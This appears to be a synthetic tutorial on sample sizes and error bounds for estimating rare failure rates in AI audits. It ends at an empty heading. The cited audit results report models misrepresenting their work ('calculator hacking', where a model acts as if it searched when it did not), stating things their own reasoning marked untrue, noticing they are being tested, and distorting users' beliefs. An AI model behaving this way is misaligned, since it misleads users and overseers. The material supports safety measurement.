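# Estimating many rare AI failure rates from one audit sample

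## Prevalence, audit samples and relative error

A language model picks each word at random according to a set of probabilities, so it can handle the same request well a thousand times and badly once. Developers, regulators and outside testers want to know how often bad outputs occur. Nobody can read everything a popular model writes, so an auditor reads a sample, counts the failures of each kind and infers the rates from the counts.

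Many worrying AI failures occur in fewer than one output in a thousand, but a widely used chatbot can still produce a lot of them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude and found that 0.076% had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality. They estimate that, at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Testing before release can easily miss events this rare. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, point out that people now use these models so much that events almost impossible to observe in testing will happen regularly after release.

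### Failure types, populations and units

A *failure type* is a defined kind of harmful or unwanted output, which each output either shows or does not show. The *population* is all the outputs the auditor wants to describe, such as every answer a chatbot gave in March. The *prevalence* of a failure type, written p, is the share of the population that shows it. The *audit sample* is the n outputs that the auditor draws and checks for every failure type. If K of them show a given type, the *sample proportion* K/n, written p̂, is the natural estimate of p.

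In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI ran an audit of this form on ChatGPT. They took about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations from two weeks of March 2026 and used another model to grade the final answer in each for 20 failure types. The rarest, at 2.2 per 100,000 answers, was GPT-5.4 remarking in its reasoning that it was being tested. The most common, at 322.3 per 100,000, was presenting something as true that its own reasoning had marked as untrue. These rates cover only part of the model's use, because the audit excluded business customers, API traffic, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to share their data.

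Measured failure rates also depend on the grading. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a harm rate is not a property of a model, because changing the scoring rule, the sampling protocol or the way of eliciting the harm changes the rate even when the model stays the same.

Prevalence is an average over two sources of chance, the requests people send and the answers the model happens to give. A prevalence of 1 in 10,000 could mean that one request in 10,000 always produces the failure, or that every request produces it once in 10,000 tries. Real models have some failures of the second kind. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found requests for which a harmful answer appeared only after 10,000 or more attempts. An auditor who draws one answer per request cannot tell the two situations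 apart, but does not need to in order to estimate the prevalence p.

The choice of unit can change the reported rate several times over. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages, and heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot in 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. The user rate is seven times the message rate in the first case and five times in the second, so no fixed factor converts between the units. Suppose 1,000 users send 100 messages each and ten of the 100,000 messages show the problem. The rate per message is 0.01%, but the rate per user is 1% if ten different people sent those messages and 0.1% if one person sent them all. Sharma and colleagues count conversations, so their figures aren't comparable with OpenAI's per-answer rates. Below, an output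 is a single answer unless a source counts differently.

### Absolute and relative error

The absolute error of an estimate is the difference between p̂ and p, and the relative error is that difference divided by p. An absolute error of 0.01 percentage points is negligible if the true rate is 5%, because the auditor would report, for example, 5.01%. But if the true rate is 0.01%, the same error is as large as the rate itself, and the auditor would report either 0.02% or zero.

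McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, examined audits planned with a fixed absolute margin of error. They used the textbook 95% confidence interval, a range that should contain the true rate in 95% of samples. With a margin of 4 percentage points, the usual cautious formula gives a sample size of about 600 draws. For an event with a true rate of 1 in 10,000, the interval from those 600 draws contains the true rate in only 5.8% of samples. About 94% of samples contain no events, and the interval then shrinks to the single point zero. A margin of 0.04 percentage points requires six million draws, and for an event with a rate of one in a million, the interval still extends from zero to about 400 times the true rate. McGrath and Burke recommend setting the margin as a fraction of the true rate, between 0.1 and 0.5.

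Williams and colleagues came to prefer relative error for practical reasons. Before they looked at the real GPT-5.4 traffic, they forecast the model's failure rates by having it answer old conversations. For "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search, they forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and the true figure was 35.2. For concealing uncertainty, they forecast 339.0 and the true figure was 246.8. The error for concealing uncertainty was nearly three times as large in absolute terms, but that forecast was off by a factor of only 1.4. The calculator hacking forecast was off by a factor of 21, and it is the one that would have misled anyone planning around the forecasts.

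A relative error of at most 50% allows estimates from half the true rate to one and a half times it, so an estimate can be too low by a factor of 2 but too high by a factor of only 1.5. An estimate of zero has a relative error of 100%, however rare the failure.

### Why precision depends on the number of failures

Suppose that each output in the sample shows the failure with the same probability p, and that the outcome for one output carries no information about any other. The count K then follows the binomial distribution:

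P(K = k) = C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n outputs fail. The spread of K follows in a few steps. Score each output 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not. The average score is p. Since 0 and 1 equal their own squares, the average squared score is also p, and the variance of one score is p − p², or p(1 − p). Variances of independent draws add up, so K has mean np and variance np(1 − p). The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, the typical distance of K from its mean. Dividing it by the mean gives the relative standard error:

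√(np(1 − p)) / np = √((1 − p) / np) ≈ 1/√(np)

The last step works because 1 − p is very close to 1 for a rare failure. Here np is the *expected count*, the number of failures of one type that the sample should contain on average. The relative standard error is about 32% with 10 expected failures, 10% with 100 and 5% with 400, so halving it takes four times as many expected failures.

Sample size affects relative error only through the expected number of failures. A sample of 1,000 outputs with a failure rate of 10% and a sample of a million outputs with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 both have 100 expected failures, so their estimates have about the same relative error. *Efficiency of Estimating Functions of Means in Rare-Event Contexts* (Nakayama and Tuffin, 2023) shows that the sample needed for a fixed relative precision grows roughly as 1/p, where p is the failure rate, so a failure that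 is ten times rarer needs a sample about ten times larger.

The rates that Williams and colleagues measured show how much failure rates can vary within a single audit. The percentages below are the relative standard errors, calculated as 1/√(np), for independent samples of two sizes, assuming the measured rates are the true ones.

| Failure type | Rate per 100,000 answers | Error with n = 100,000 | Error with n = 700,000 |
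|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 5.6% | 2.1% |
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 9.5% | 3.6% |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 17% | 6.4% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 30% | 11% |
| Awareness of being tested | 2.2 | 67% | 25% |

Published intervals agree with the rule. Sharma and colleagues report that 0.018% of their 1.5 million conversations, or about 270, showed signs that a user had acted against their own values under the assistant's influence, with a 95% interval of 0.016% to 0.021%. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors each way, so the rule gives a margin of 1.96/√270, or 12%, and an interval of 0.016% to 0.020%. For beliefs that the assistant had actually distorted, they report a rate of 0.048%, or about 720 conversations, with an interval of 0.045% to 0.052%. The rule gives a margin of 7%, which also matches to within rounding. These intervals cover only sampling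 error. Sharma and colleagues think both rates are probably too low, because people who come to regret following the assistant's advice may never return to the conversation to mention it.

Health statisticians use the same arithmetic. In *Questions About Death Rates* (2014), the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) flagged any death rate based on fewer than 20 deaths as unreliable because its relative standard error was 23% or more. For 19 deaths, the relative standard error is 1/√19, or 22.9%. The CDC introduced new standards for presenting rates starting with 2023 data. Its guidance treats even a complete count of deaths as subject to chance, since the same circumstances could have produced a different count. Likewise, an auditor who reads every output from one week gets only an estimate of the model's underlying failure rate, and that estimate is subject to chance.

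### The prevalence floor

An auditor can't know in advance how precise an estimate will be without knowing the failure rate p, which the audit is supposed to find. Bai and Lam (2024) describe this circularity in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators*. An auditor who finds 30 failures and concludes that the expected count np is about 30, and therefore that the estimate is reasonably precise, has already assumed that the observed count is close to its expected value.

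If the prevalence p can be arbitrarily small, no sample size is large enough to guarantee a small relative error. With a sample of 100,000 and a failure type whose prevalence is one in a million, no possible count puts the estimate within 50% of the true prevalence. If the sample contains no failures, the estimate is zero and the relative error is 100%. If it contains one, the estimate is 1 in 100,000, which is ten times too high, and any more failures make the error larger.

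So the auditor chooses a *prevalence floor*, p₀, and promises a given relative error only for failure types at least that common. Two more numbers complete the promise: ε, the largest relative error that the auditor will accept, and δ, the chance that an unlucky sample breaks the promise. For a single failure type with p ≥ p₀, it reads:

P(|p̂ − p| ≤ εp) ≥ 1 − δ

*Relative (p,ε)-Approximations in Geometry* (Har-Peled and Sharir, 2009) studies a formal version that also covers sets below the floor. Sets above the floor get relative error ε, and smaller sets get an absolute error of at most ε times the floor. With a floor of 1 in 10,000 and ε = 0.5, a failure that occurs once in a million outputs might be estimated at 5 in 100,000. That estimate is 50 times the true rate, but it still places the failure below the floor.

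The relative guarantee with a floor also needs far fewer draws than a uniform absolute margin. Har-Peled (2009), in *Carnival of Samplings*, gives roughly 1/(ε²p₀) draws for the relative guarantee and roughly 1/p₀² for an absolute error of p₀ everywhere. With ε = 0.5 and p₀ = 0.0001, and leaving out constants and logarithms, that is 40,000 draws against 100 million. The absolute guarantee needs so many because it must also hold for events with rates near 50%, whose counts vary the most.

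### A running example: 20 failure types

As a running example, an auditor tracks 20 failure types in one sample, with a floor of 1 in 10,000, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05. All 20 estimates must hold simultaneously with 95% confidence. If a type's true rate is exactly at the floor, its estimate may fall anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5 per 10,000. This requirement is loose by the standards of an opinion poll, and it is close to real practice, since 15 of the 20 rates that Williams and colleagues measured are above this floor.

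The unknown is the sample size n. A sample of 100,000 is too small because a type at the floor then has ten expected failures, and its estimate is good enough only if the actual count is between 5 and 15. That happens in about 92% of samples, which falls short of 95% for one type, let alone for 20. The Chernoff bound, an exponentially small upper limit on the chance that a count is far from its expected value, gives a sample size that is guaranteed to be large enough.

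An auditor may only need to see a failure once, which is much easier than estimating its rate. When a sample is expected to contain three failures, there is a 95% chance of seeing at least one, although the relative standard error of the estimated rate is 58%. One sighting can be enough, because a reproduced harmful output shows that the model can produce it. Kaur observes that a sample with no failures, whatever its size, is almost no evidence about whether the model can produce one. Williams and colleagues planned part of their audit around sightings. They assumed that they would notice any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times. They calculated that 700,000 answers would expose any kind with a prevalence of about 0.003% or more, with at most a 5% chance of missing any of up to ten new kinds.

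A regulator may only need to know that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. A sample with no failures can support that limit even though it gives no usable estimate of the rate.

All of these calculations assume that the outputs are drawn independently. The failure types can be correlated, because each type's count is still binomial even if one output can show two types at once. An auditor who picks single outputs at random from a large log gets independent draws, even if the log is full of near-identical conversations. Sampling whole conversations, or a hundred answers to each of a thousand prompts, does not give independent draws, because outputs with a common source tend to fail together. A hundred failures that all come from three prompts therefore do not give the 10% precision that a hundred independent failures would.

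## How many samples one rare failure needs

For a single failure type from the running example with a prevalence p of exactly 1 in 10,000, the auditor needs a sample size n at which the count K falls within 50% of its expected value np in at least 95% of samples. A computer can find such an n by trial, which is sensible for one particular audit. A formula is better for planning because it shows how the required sample size depends on prevalence, relative error and error probability. The Chernoff bound gives a formula that holds at every sample size.

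### The Chernoff bound, step by step

The derivation starts from Markov's inequality. If a quantity X is never negative and has average E[X], then

P(X ≥ a) ≤ E[X] / a

The inequality holds because if more than a third of a population earned at least three times the average income, that third alone would earn more than the whole population. The inequality is nearly useless when applied directly to K, because it only limits the chance that K reaches 1.5 times its expected value to 1/1.5, or 67%, whatever the sample size.

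It becomes powerful when applied to exp(tK), the number e raised to the power tK, for some positive t. Because the exponential always increases, K is at least (1 + ε)np exactly when exp(tK) is at least exp(t(1 + ε)np). Markov's inequality then gives

P(K ≥ (1 + ε)np) ≤ E[exp(tK)] / exp(t(1 + ε)np)

The average on the right is easy to limit. K is the sum of n scores, each 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, so exp(tK) is a product of n factors. A factor equals exp(t) with probability p and 1 with probability 1 − p, so its average is 1 + p(exp(t) − 1). Since 1 + x is never more than exp(x), that average is at most exp(p(exp(t) − 1)). For independent draws, the average of the product is the product of the averages, which is at most exp(np(exp(t) − 1)). This is the only step that needs independence, and without it the rest of the argument fails. Putting the pieces together:

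P(K ≥ (1 + ε)np) ≤ exp(np[exp(t) − 1 − t(1 + ε)])

This holds for every positive t, so one may pick the t that makes the right side smallest. Setting the derivative of the bracket to zero gives exp(t) = 1 + ε, or t = ln(1 + ε), and the bound becomes

P(K ≥ (1 + ε)np) ≤ exp(−np[(1 + ε) ln(1 + ε) − ε])

A slightly looser bound with a simpler exponent is easier to use for planning. Because ln(1 + ε) is at least 2ε/(2 + ε), the bracket is at least ε²/(2 + ε), which is at least ε²/3 for ε up to 1.

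The same steps with exp(−tK) limit the chance of a count that is too low. The best choice is t = −ln(1 − ε), and the result is at most exp(−ε²np/2), slightly stronger than the limit for high counts. Lin and Schafer, in *Chernoff Bound & Union Bound*, give both limits in this form. Adding them, and using the weaker exponent for both, produces the version used from here on:

P(|K − np| ≥ εnp) ≤ 2 exp(−ε²np/3), for 0 < ε ≤ 1

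Dividing K and np by n turns the left side into the chance that the estimate p̂ has a relative error of ε or more.

### The sample size for one type

The auditor wants the right side to be no more than δ. Solving for n gives

n = 3 ln(2/δ) / (ε²p)

With ε = 0.5, δ = 0.05 and p = 0.0001, ln(2/δ) is 3.69 and n is about 443,000. That sample should contain 44 failures on average. If the failure is more common than the floor, np is larger and the bound is smaller, so a sample large enough for the floor is also large enough for any higher prevalence.

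If p̂ is within 50% of p, then p lies between two thirds of p̂ and twice p̂. An auditor who counts 40 failures in 443,000 outputs would estimate a rate of 0.9 per 10,000 and could put the true rate between 0.6 and 1.8 per 10,000, as long as the true rate is not below the floor.

The number of draws required depends much more on prevalence and relative error than on the error probability. It scales with the first two in the same way as in the relative standard error calculation, rising to 4.4 million for a failure ten times rarer and 1.8 million for a relative error of 25%. Cutting the error probability fiftyfold, from 5% to 0.1%, only about doubles the number of draws, to 912,000. This slow growth is the reason for using the exponential bound.

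Chebyshev's inequality, the usual alternative, needs only the variance of K. It limits the chance of a miss to about 1/(ε²np), so the sample must grow in proportion to 1/δ. This requires 800,000 draws at δ = 0.05, not quite double the Chernoff figure, and 40 million at δ = 0.001. Lin and Schafer show the same contrast with coin flips. In 800 fair flips, the chance of missing the expected 400 heads by 40 or more is about 0.5%. Chebyshev's inequality limits it to 12.5%, while the Chernoff bound gives a weaker limit of about 30%. For 8,000 flips and a miss of 400 or more, the Chebyshev limit is 1.25% and the Chernoff limit is about one in a hundred million.

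### Why an absolute-error bound costs so much more

Hoeffding's inequality is the standard tool for absolute error. For independent draws it states that

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ a) ≤ 2 exp(−2na²)

where a is the absolute error. The prevalence does not appear on the right, which is convenient when nobody knows it. Jiang and Hickernell (2014), in *Guaranteed Monte Carlo Methods for Bernoulli Random Variables*, built an automatic procedure on it: the user supplies a tolerance and a confidence level, and the program draws ln(2/δ)/(2a²) samples.

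To match the running example, a must be half of 1 in 10,000, or 0.00005. The formula then gives about 740 million draws, 1,667 times the Chernoff figure. The ratio of the two formulas is exactly 1/(6p), so it grows as failures get rarer. Like every uniform absolute guarantee, Hoeffding's inequality must also cover rates near 50%, where the variance of a single score is 0.25, compared with 0.0001 at the floor.

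Jiang and Hickernell's own tests showed that their procedure used more samples than it needed. They ran 500 trials with rates between 0.001 and 0.1 and a guaranteed confidence of 95%, and all 500 estimates met the tolerance. For small rates, the errors were far below the tolerance. When they tried to adapt the procedure to relative error, the number of samples grew as 1/(pε)², which they called "extravagant for small p". They had expected that roughly 1/(pε²) would be possible. The Chernoff bound achieves this slower growth once the auditor has chosen a floor.

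### Closer calculations

The Chernoff figure is safe but much larger than necessary. At 443,000 draws, the true chance of a relative error above 50% is about 0.1%, not 5%. Some of the excess comes from simplifying the exponents to ε²/3. Keeping the original exponents for high and low counts reduces the sample to about 298,000. The rest of the excess comes from Markov's inequality.

The normal approximation treats K as if it followed a bell curve with mean np and standard deviation √(np). The estimate is within 50% in 95% of samples when half of np equals 1.96 standard deviations, so

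n ≈ 1.96² / (ε²p)

which is about 154,000 draws and 15.4 expected failures. The exact binomial calculation needs a computer. It adds up the probabilities of every acceptable count and finds the smallest n that reaches 95% at the floor and at every prevalence above it. The answer is about 153,000, close to a third of the Chernoff figure. The rarest failure in the audit by Williams and colleagues, with about 15 cases, is right at this limit.

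In the exact calculation, the chance of success does not rise smoothly with n, because counts are whole numbers. At 140,000 draws and a prevalence of exactly 1 in 10,000, the expected count is 14, any count from 7 to 21 is acceptable, and the chance of success is 95.7%. If the prevalence is slightly higher, a count of 7 is no longer within 50% of the expected count, and the chance drops to 94.0%. An auditor who tested only the 1-in-10,000 floor would wrongly conclude that 140,000 draws were enough.

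| Method | Draws | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 740 million | 74,000 |
| Chebyshev | 800,000 | 80 |
| Chernoff, simplified | 443,000 | 44 |
| Chernoff, full exponents | 298,000 | 30 |
| Normal approximation | 154,000 | 15.4 |
| Exact binomial | 153,000 | 15.3 |

The exact calculation is the right choice for setting a labeling budget, since it gives the same guarantee as the Chernoff bound with fewer labels. The Chernoff bound is useful in a proof, or for seeing how the required sample size changes with p, ε and δ without rerunning the calculation. The normal approximation is good for a quick check, but it carries no guarantee and gets worse for small error probabilities. At δ = 0.001 it gives about 433,000 draws, but the true chance of a miss at that size is about 0.14% rather than the intended 0.1%, because high counts are more likely than the normal distribution predicts.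 This inaccuracy matters most in an audit of many failure types, where each type gets only a small share of the total error probability.

After sampling, the auditor must again choose a method, this time to calculate an interval for the true rate from the observed count. For a failure with a true rate of one in a million, Bai and Lam simulated 100,000 samples at each of several sample sizes and recorded how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate. The Wilson interval in their comparison uses the normal approximation with the variance implied by each candidate rate instead of the variance estimated from the sample. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval keeps every rate that gives at least a 2.5% chance of a count at or below the observed one and at least a 2.5% chance of a count at or above it.

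| Expected failures | Normal | Wilson | Exact | Chernoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.0% | 96.3% | 98.0% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 92.6% | 96.3% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| 30 | 93.1% | 94.5% | 95.5% | 99.6% |
| 100 | 94.5% | 94.9% | 95.5% | 99.6% |

Bai and Lam recommend the exact interval when the confidence level must hold, and the Wilson interval otherwise. They advise against reporting Chernoff intervals, which are valid but far too wide.

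### Why the cost must grow as 1/p

No estimator can manage with many fewer draws than the sample proportion needs, because most small samples contain no examples of a rare failure.

Suppose we want to estimate a model's failure rate from n independent outputs, each marked as failing or not, with a relative error of at most 50% at 95% confidence. Model A fails once in 10,000 outputs, and model B fails slightly more than three times in 10,000. An acceptable estimate is at most 1.5 per 10,000 for A and above 1.5 per 10,000 for B, so no single estimate is acceptable for both.

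If the sample contains no failures, the estimator must return the same number under both models, and that number is wrong for at least one of them. A sample with no failures has probability of about exp(−n/10,000) under A and exp(−3n/10,000) under B, so the estimator's chance of error under one of the models is at least exp(−3n/10,000). Keeping that chance below 5% takes about 10,000 draws. By the same argument, a failure ten times rarer takes about 100,000 draws, and the number needed grows in proportion to 1/p.

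The factor 1/ε² has a similar origin. An estimator with relative error ε must distinguish a rate of p from a rate of about (1 + 2ε)p. The expected counts under those two rates differ by 2εnp, while each count varies by about √(np) by chance. The difference is larger than the chance variation only when np exceeds 1/(4ε²).

Huber (2013), in *An unbiased estimate for the probability of heads on a coin*, turns this into a theorem that also covers methods which decide during sampling when to stop. The proof uses the sequential probability ratio test of the statistician Abraham Wald, which distinguishes two candidate rates with the fewest draws on average. Any method that places the estimate within a factor of 1 + ε of the truth, with an error probability of at most δ/2, needs on average at least

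(1 + 2ε)(1 − δ) ln((2 − δ)/δ) / (5ε²p)

draws. For a factor of 1.5, an error probability of 5% and a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, that comes to about 42,000. So the exact calculation's 153,000 could in principle leave some room for improvement in the constant, but none in the dependence on p.

This limit holds for samples drawn directly from the population. An auditor who can make failures more likely in a known way, and then correct for it, is not bound by the limit because they have more information than a list of passes and failures.

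### Approximate counting

The sample-size formula first became important in computer science, for counting sets too large to list. Suppose a logical formula has 30 yes-or-no variables, and we want to know how many of the 2³⁰ settings, about a billion, make it true. Checking one setting is easy, but checking all of them is slow, and with 100 variables it is impossible. We can instead estimate the count by drawing settings at random, finding the share that make the logical formula true, and multiplying that share by the total number of settings.

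The total number of settings is known exactly, so the estimated count of settings that make the formula true has the same relative error as their estimated share. If 1 in 10,000 settings makes the formula true, the count is about 107,000, and 443,000 random draws give an estimate within 50% of the true count with 95% confidence. Relative error is the natural standard here for the same reason as in an audit.

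Karp, Luby and Madras set out the theory in *Monte Carlo approximation algorithms for enumeration problems* (1989). Their zero-one estimator theorem, as Pradhan and Dagum (2013), in *Optimal Monte Carlo Estimation of Belief Network Inference*, state it, gives a sufficient sample size of

n = 4 ln(2/δ) / (ε²p)

The formula has the same form as the one above, with a 4 in place of the 3, and gives 590,000 draws in the running example. Huber lists other problems that reduce to estimating a hit ratio, including finding the volume of a convex body and counting the points with whole-number coordinates inside a many-sided solid.

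The method works poorly when solutions are very rare, and an auditor looking for rare failures has the same problem. If a formula with 100 variables is true for only a million settings, the hit ratio is about 10⁻²⁴, and no feasible number of draws is likely to find one. Much of the work in approximate counting therefore goes into finding a smaller set to sample from that still contains every solution, as the Karp–Luby sampler does for a union of events.

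Pradhan and Dagum wanted to estimate probabilities in belief networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities used, for instance, to relate diseases to symptoms. Calculating one of these probabilities exactly can take impossibly long, so they estimated it by simulation. The theorem was hard to apply because its formula for n contains the rate that the simulation is supposed to find.

### Drawing until enough failures appear

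An auditor has the same difficulty, and can avoid it by setting a prevalence floor and planning for that worst case, as Pradhan and Dagum could do with a lower limit derived from the network's own probabilities. This wastes draws when the failure turns out to be common. A failure type with a prevalence of 1% would appear about 4,430 times in the 443,000 outputs, a hundred times as often as the target precision requires.

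An auditor who uses a pilot sample to estimate p and set n can end up with too small a sample. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, a pilot of 20,000 outputs contains two failures on average, but it has a 14% chance of containing four or more. In that case, the auditor would estimate p to be at least twice its true value and draw half the necessary sample or less.

Dagum, Karp, Luby and Ross found a better answer in *An optimal algorithm for Monte Carlo estimation* (2000). Instead of fixing the number of draws and counting failures, they fix the number of failures and count draws. Huber states their rule as follows for outputs that either fail or pass: keep drawing until the number of failures reaches

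1 + 4(e − 2)(1 + ε) ln(2/δ) / ε²

and then divide the number of failures by the number of draws. Here e is about 2.718, so 4(e − 2) is about 2.87. The prevalence does not appear anywhere in the rule. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05 the threshold is 64.6, so the auditor stops at the 65th failure. One failure turns up every 1/p draws on average, so the expected run is 65/p.

The rule works because, when failures are rare, the standard deviation of the gaps between them is nearly proportional to their average length. The number of draws from one failure to the next has mean 1/p and standard deviation √(1 − p)/p, which are almost equal when p is small. The average of k gaps therefore has a relative standard error of about 1/√k at any small p, so the precision depends only on k.

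Huber's improvement, the Gamma Bernoulli approximation scheme, makes this exact. For every output, the auditor draws a random waiting time from an exponential distribution with mean 1 and adds it to a running total R. The auditor stops sampling at the kth failure and estimates the failure rate as (k − 1)/R.

The added randomness makes the distribution of the estimate's relative error independent of p. The number of draws from one failure to the next is random, and the sum of their waiting times is exactly exponential with mean 1/p. After k failures, pR therefore follows a gamma distribution that depends only on k. The ratio of the estimate to the true rate is (k − 1)/(pR), so its distribution is known before the first draw. Subtracting 1 from k makes the estimate unbiased, since it would otherwise slightly overstate the rate because the run always ends on a failure.

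Huber (2022), in *Tight relative estimation in the mean of Bernoulli random variables*, describes how to find k. A computer looks for the smallest k at which a gamma variable with shape k and rate k − 1 falls outside the range from 1/(1 + ε) to 1/(1 − ε) with probability at most δ. For ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05 the answer is 17. Huber's earlier paper also proves a closed formula that is sufficient for ε below 0.75:

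k ≥ 2 ln(2/δ) / (ε²(1 − 4ε/3))

It gives 89 in this example, so the direct calculation is again worth doing. The expected number of draws for each method depends on the true prevalence as follows.

| True prevalence | Fixed Chernoff plan | Dagum and colleagues, k = 65 | Huber, k = 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 443,000 | 6,500 | 1,700 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 443,000 | 65,000 | 17,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 443,000 | 650,000 | 170,000 |
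| 1 in 1,000,000 | 443,000, no promise | 65 million | 17 million |

At the floor, Huber's scheme needs about 11% more draws than the exact binomial plan, which requires knowing the floor. The gap is smaller in Huber's own comparison, which uses a tighter precision. For a relative error of 10%, 95% confidence and a rate of 1%, the scheme needs 38,500 draws on average. The exact binomial calculation would need 37,550 if the true rate were known, and the rule of Dagum and colleagues needs 116,700. The 2022 paper adds a two-stage method that needs even fewer draws when the event is common. The largest speed-up that any method could achieve over Huber's original scheme is a factor of 1/(1 − p), which is barely above 1 for a rare failure.

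Auditors who dislike mixing artificial random numbers into their data can stop at the kth failure and estimate the rate from the number of draws alone. Mendo and Hernando (2008), in *Improved Sequential Stopping Rule for Monte Carlo Simulation*, prove confidence levels for this simpler method that hold for any p, with intervals defined by a factor above and below the true rate. Gajek, Niemiro and Pokarowski (2013) measure precision by the average squared relative error and find that stopping at a set number of failures is the best possible method in the worst case. As the target error shrinks, the number of draws it needs approaches the fewest that any method could need.

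Stopping at a set number of failures also improves the textbook normal interval. Bai and Lam found that with a fixed sample size and five expected failures, the interval contained the true rate in only 87% of runs. When they sampled until five failures appeared, the interval contained it in 95.7% of runs. Sampling until the fifth failure rules out samples with almost no failures, where this interval fails.

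With this method, the auditor can't predict how many draws the audit will need. With k = 17 and a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, the number of draws has a mean of 170,000 and a standard deviation of about 41,000. If the failure never occurs, sampling never stops. A practical audit therefore needs a limit on draws, and setting one again requires a prevalence floor. If the prevalence is at the floor, a limit of 300,000 draws would cut short only about 0.4% of runs. An auditor who reaches the limit with fewer than 17 failures has good evidence that the failure is rarer than the floor, and can report that instead of an estimate.

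The saving is also smaller when one sample covers several failure types. The run has to continue until each type has at least 17 failures, so the rarest type determines its length.

### Why stopping early breaks a fixed plan

Stopping rules are legitimate, but planning for a fixed sample and then stopping early because the results look good is not. The Chernoff bound and the exact binomial calculation both describe the count at one sample size chosen in advance. Anyone who chooses the stopping point after seeing the counts has several chances to get a count that looks good by luck.

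Suppose a developer plans to read 150,000 outputs, and the true prevalence is 1 in 10,000. An estimate of half that rate or less would look good in a safety report. If the developer checks the estimate only at the end, the chance that it is that low is 1.8%. Now suppose the developer checks after 50,000, 100,000 and 150,000 outputs, and stops as soon as the estimate is that low. At the first check, the expected number of failures is only 5, and the chance of finding two or fewer is 12.5%. Over all three checks, the chance of getting such a low estimate rises to 15%, more than eight times the chance with a single check at the end, even if every output is labeled and counted correctly. If the first check comes after 10,000 outputs, there is a 37% chance of seeing no failures and stopping there.

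Adding data after seeing the estimate creates the same problem as stopping early. If a developer finishes the planned sample, dislikes the estimate and draws another 100,000 outputs, the sample size is no longer fixed in advance, because it depends on the first estimate. *Stopping rules for Monte Carlo methods* (Wu and Kawai, 2025) counts arbitrary stopping of this kind as optional stopping, particularly when the experimenter can resume the run afterwards.

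Stopping when the estimate looks precise can also go wrong, even if the auditor has no preference about the result. A common rule estimates the standard deviation from the data so far and stops when the implied margin of error is small enough. Bayer, Hoel and colleagues show by analysis and numerical examples in *On Non-Asymptotic Optimal Stopping Criteria in Monte Carlo Simulations* that a typical rule of this kind is unreliable. Rare failures are an extreme case, because at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000 there is about a 90% chance that the first 1,000 outputs contain no failures. The estimated margin of error is then zero, and the rule stops with an estimate of zero. Wu and Kawai report that early stopping can lower the true confidence level even for independent, normally distributed data, where the usual formulas should work best.

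Huber's scheme avoids this because the auditor fixes k before the first draw and the proof accounts for the random length of the run. The guarantee holds only if the auditor keeps to that k. An auditor who planned to stop at the 17th failure but stops at the 10th because the rate looks low loses the guarantee, just as the developer with the fixed plan does.

An auditor who plans to check the results three times can allow each check a third of the total error probability and report a correspondingly wider interval each time. All three intervals then contain the true rate with at least the promised confidence, so the auditor can stop after any of them. A confidence sequence uses intervals wide enough to hold at every sample size at once, so the auditor can check the results after each output.

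## Many failure types at once: the union bound

The *union bound* is the rule that the chance of at least one bad event is no more than the sum of the separate chances. It justifies giving each of three planned checks a third of the error probability, and it extends the sample-size formula from one failure type to many. If each of 20 estimates has a 5% chance of missing the target precision and the misses are independent, at least one estimate misses in 64% of samples (1 − 0.95²⁰). The auditor in the running example therefore wants a *simultaneous guarantee*, which covers all 20 estimates together.

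### The sample size for M types

The chance that at least one of two events happens is the sum of their chances minus the chance that both happen, so it is at most the sum. Adding events one at a time extends this bound to any number of events. So if each of M estimates misses with probability at most δ/M, the chance that any of them misses is at most M × δ/M = δ.

Setting the Chernoff limit for a type at the floor, 2 exp(−ε²np₀/3), equal to δ/M and solving for n gives

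n = 3 ln(2M/δ) / (ε²p₀)

The only change from the formula for one type is the M inside the logarithm. The table shows the result for the running example and the exact binomial calculation at the same share of the error probability.

| Number of types | Share of error probability per type | Draws, Chernoff | Expected failures at the floor | Draws, exact binomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 443,000 | 44 | 153,000 |
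| 20 | 0.25% | 802,000 | 80 | 387,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 1.27 million | 127 | 713,000 |

Going from 20 types to 1,000 raises the Chernoff figure by 59%, and every tenfold increase in the number of types adds 276,000 draws. Lowering the floor to cover rarer failures increases the sample far more. A floor ten times lower requires ten times as many draws, or 8 million for 20 types. Even halving the floor adds as many draws as going from 20 types to 16,000.

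For 20 types, the exact calculation again needs less than half as many draws as the Chernoff bound. The exact number rises more steeply from one type to 20, by a factor of 2.5 instead of 1.8, because the Chernoff figure for one type was already far too high. The normal approximation gives 366,000 draws for 20 types and 658,000 for 1,000 types, about 5% and 8% too few.

The number of outputs needed grows only logarithmically with the number of failure types, but somebody still has to check every output for every type. With 802,000 outputs and 20 types, that is about 16 million judgments. A grading model that marks all 20 types in one pass makes this practical, but human reviewers' work may grow nearly in proportion to the number of types on a long checklist.

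### Dependence between types

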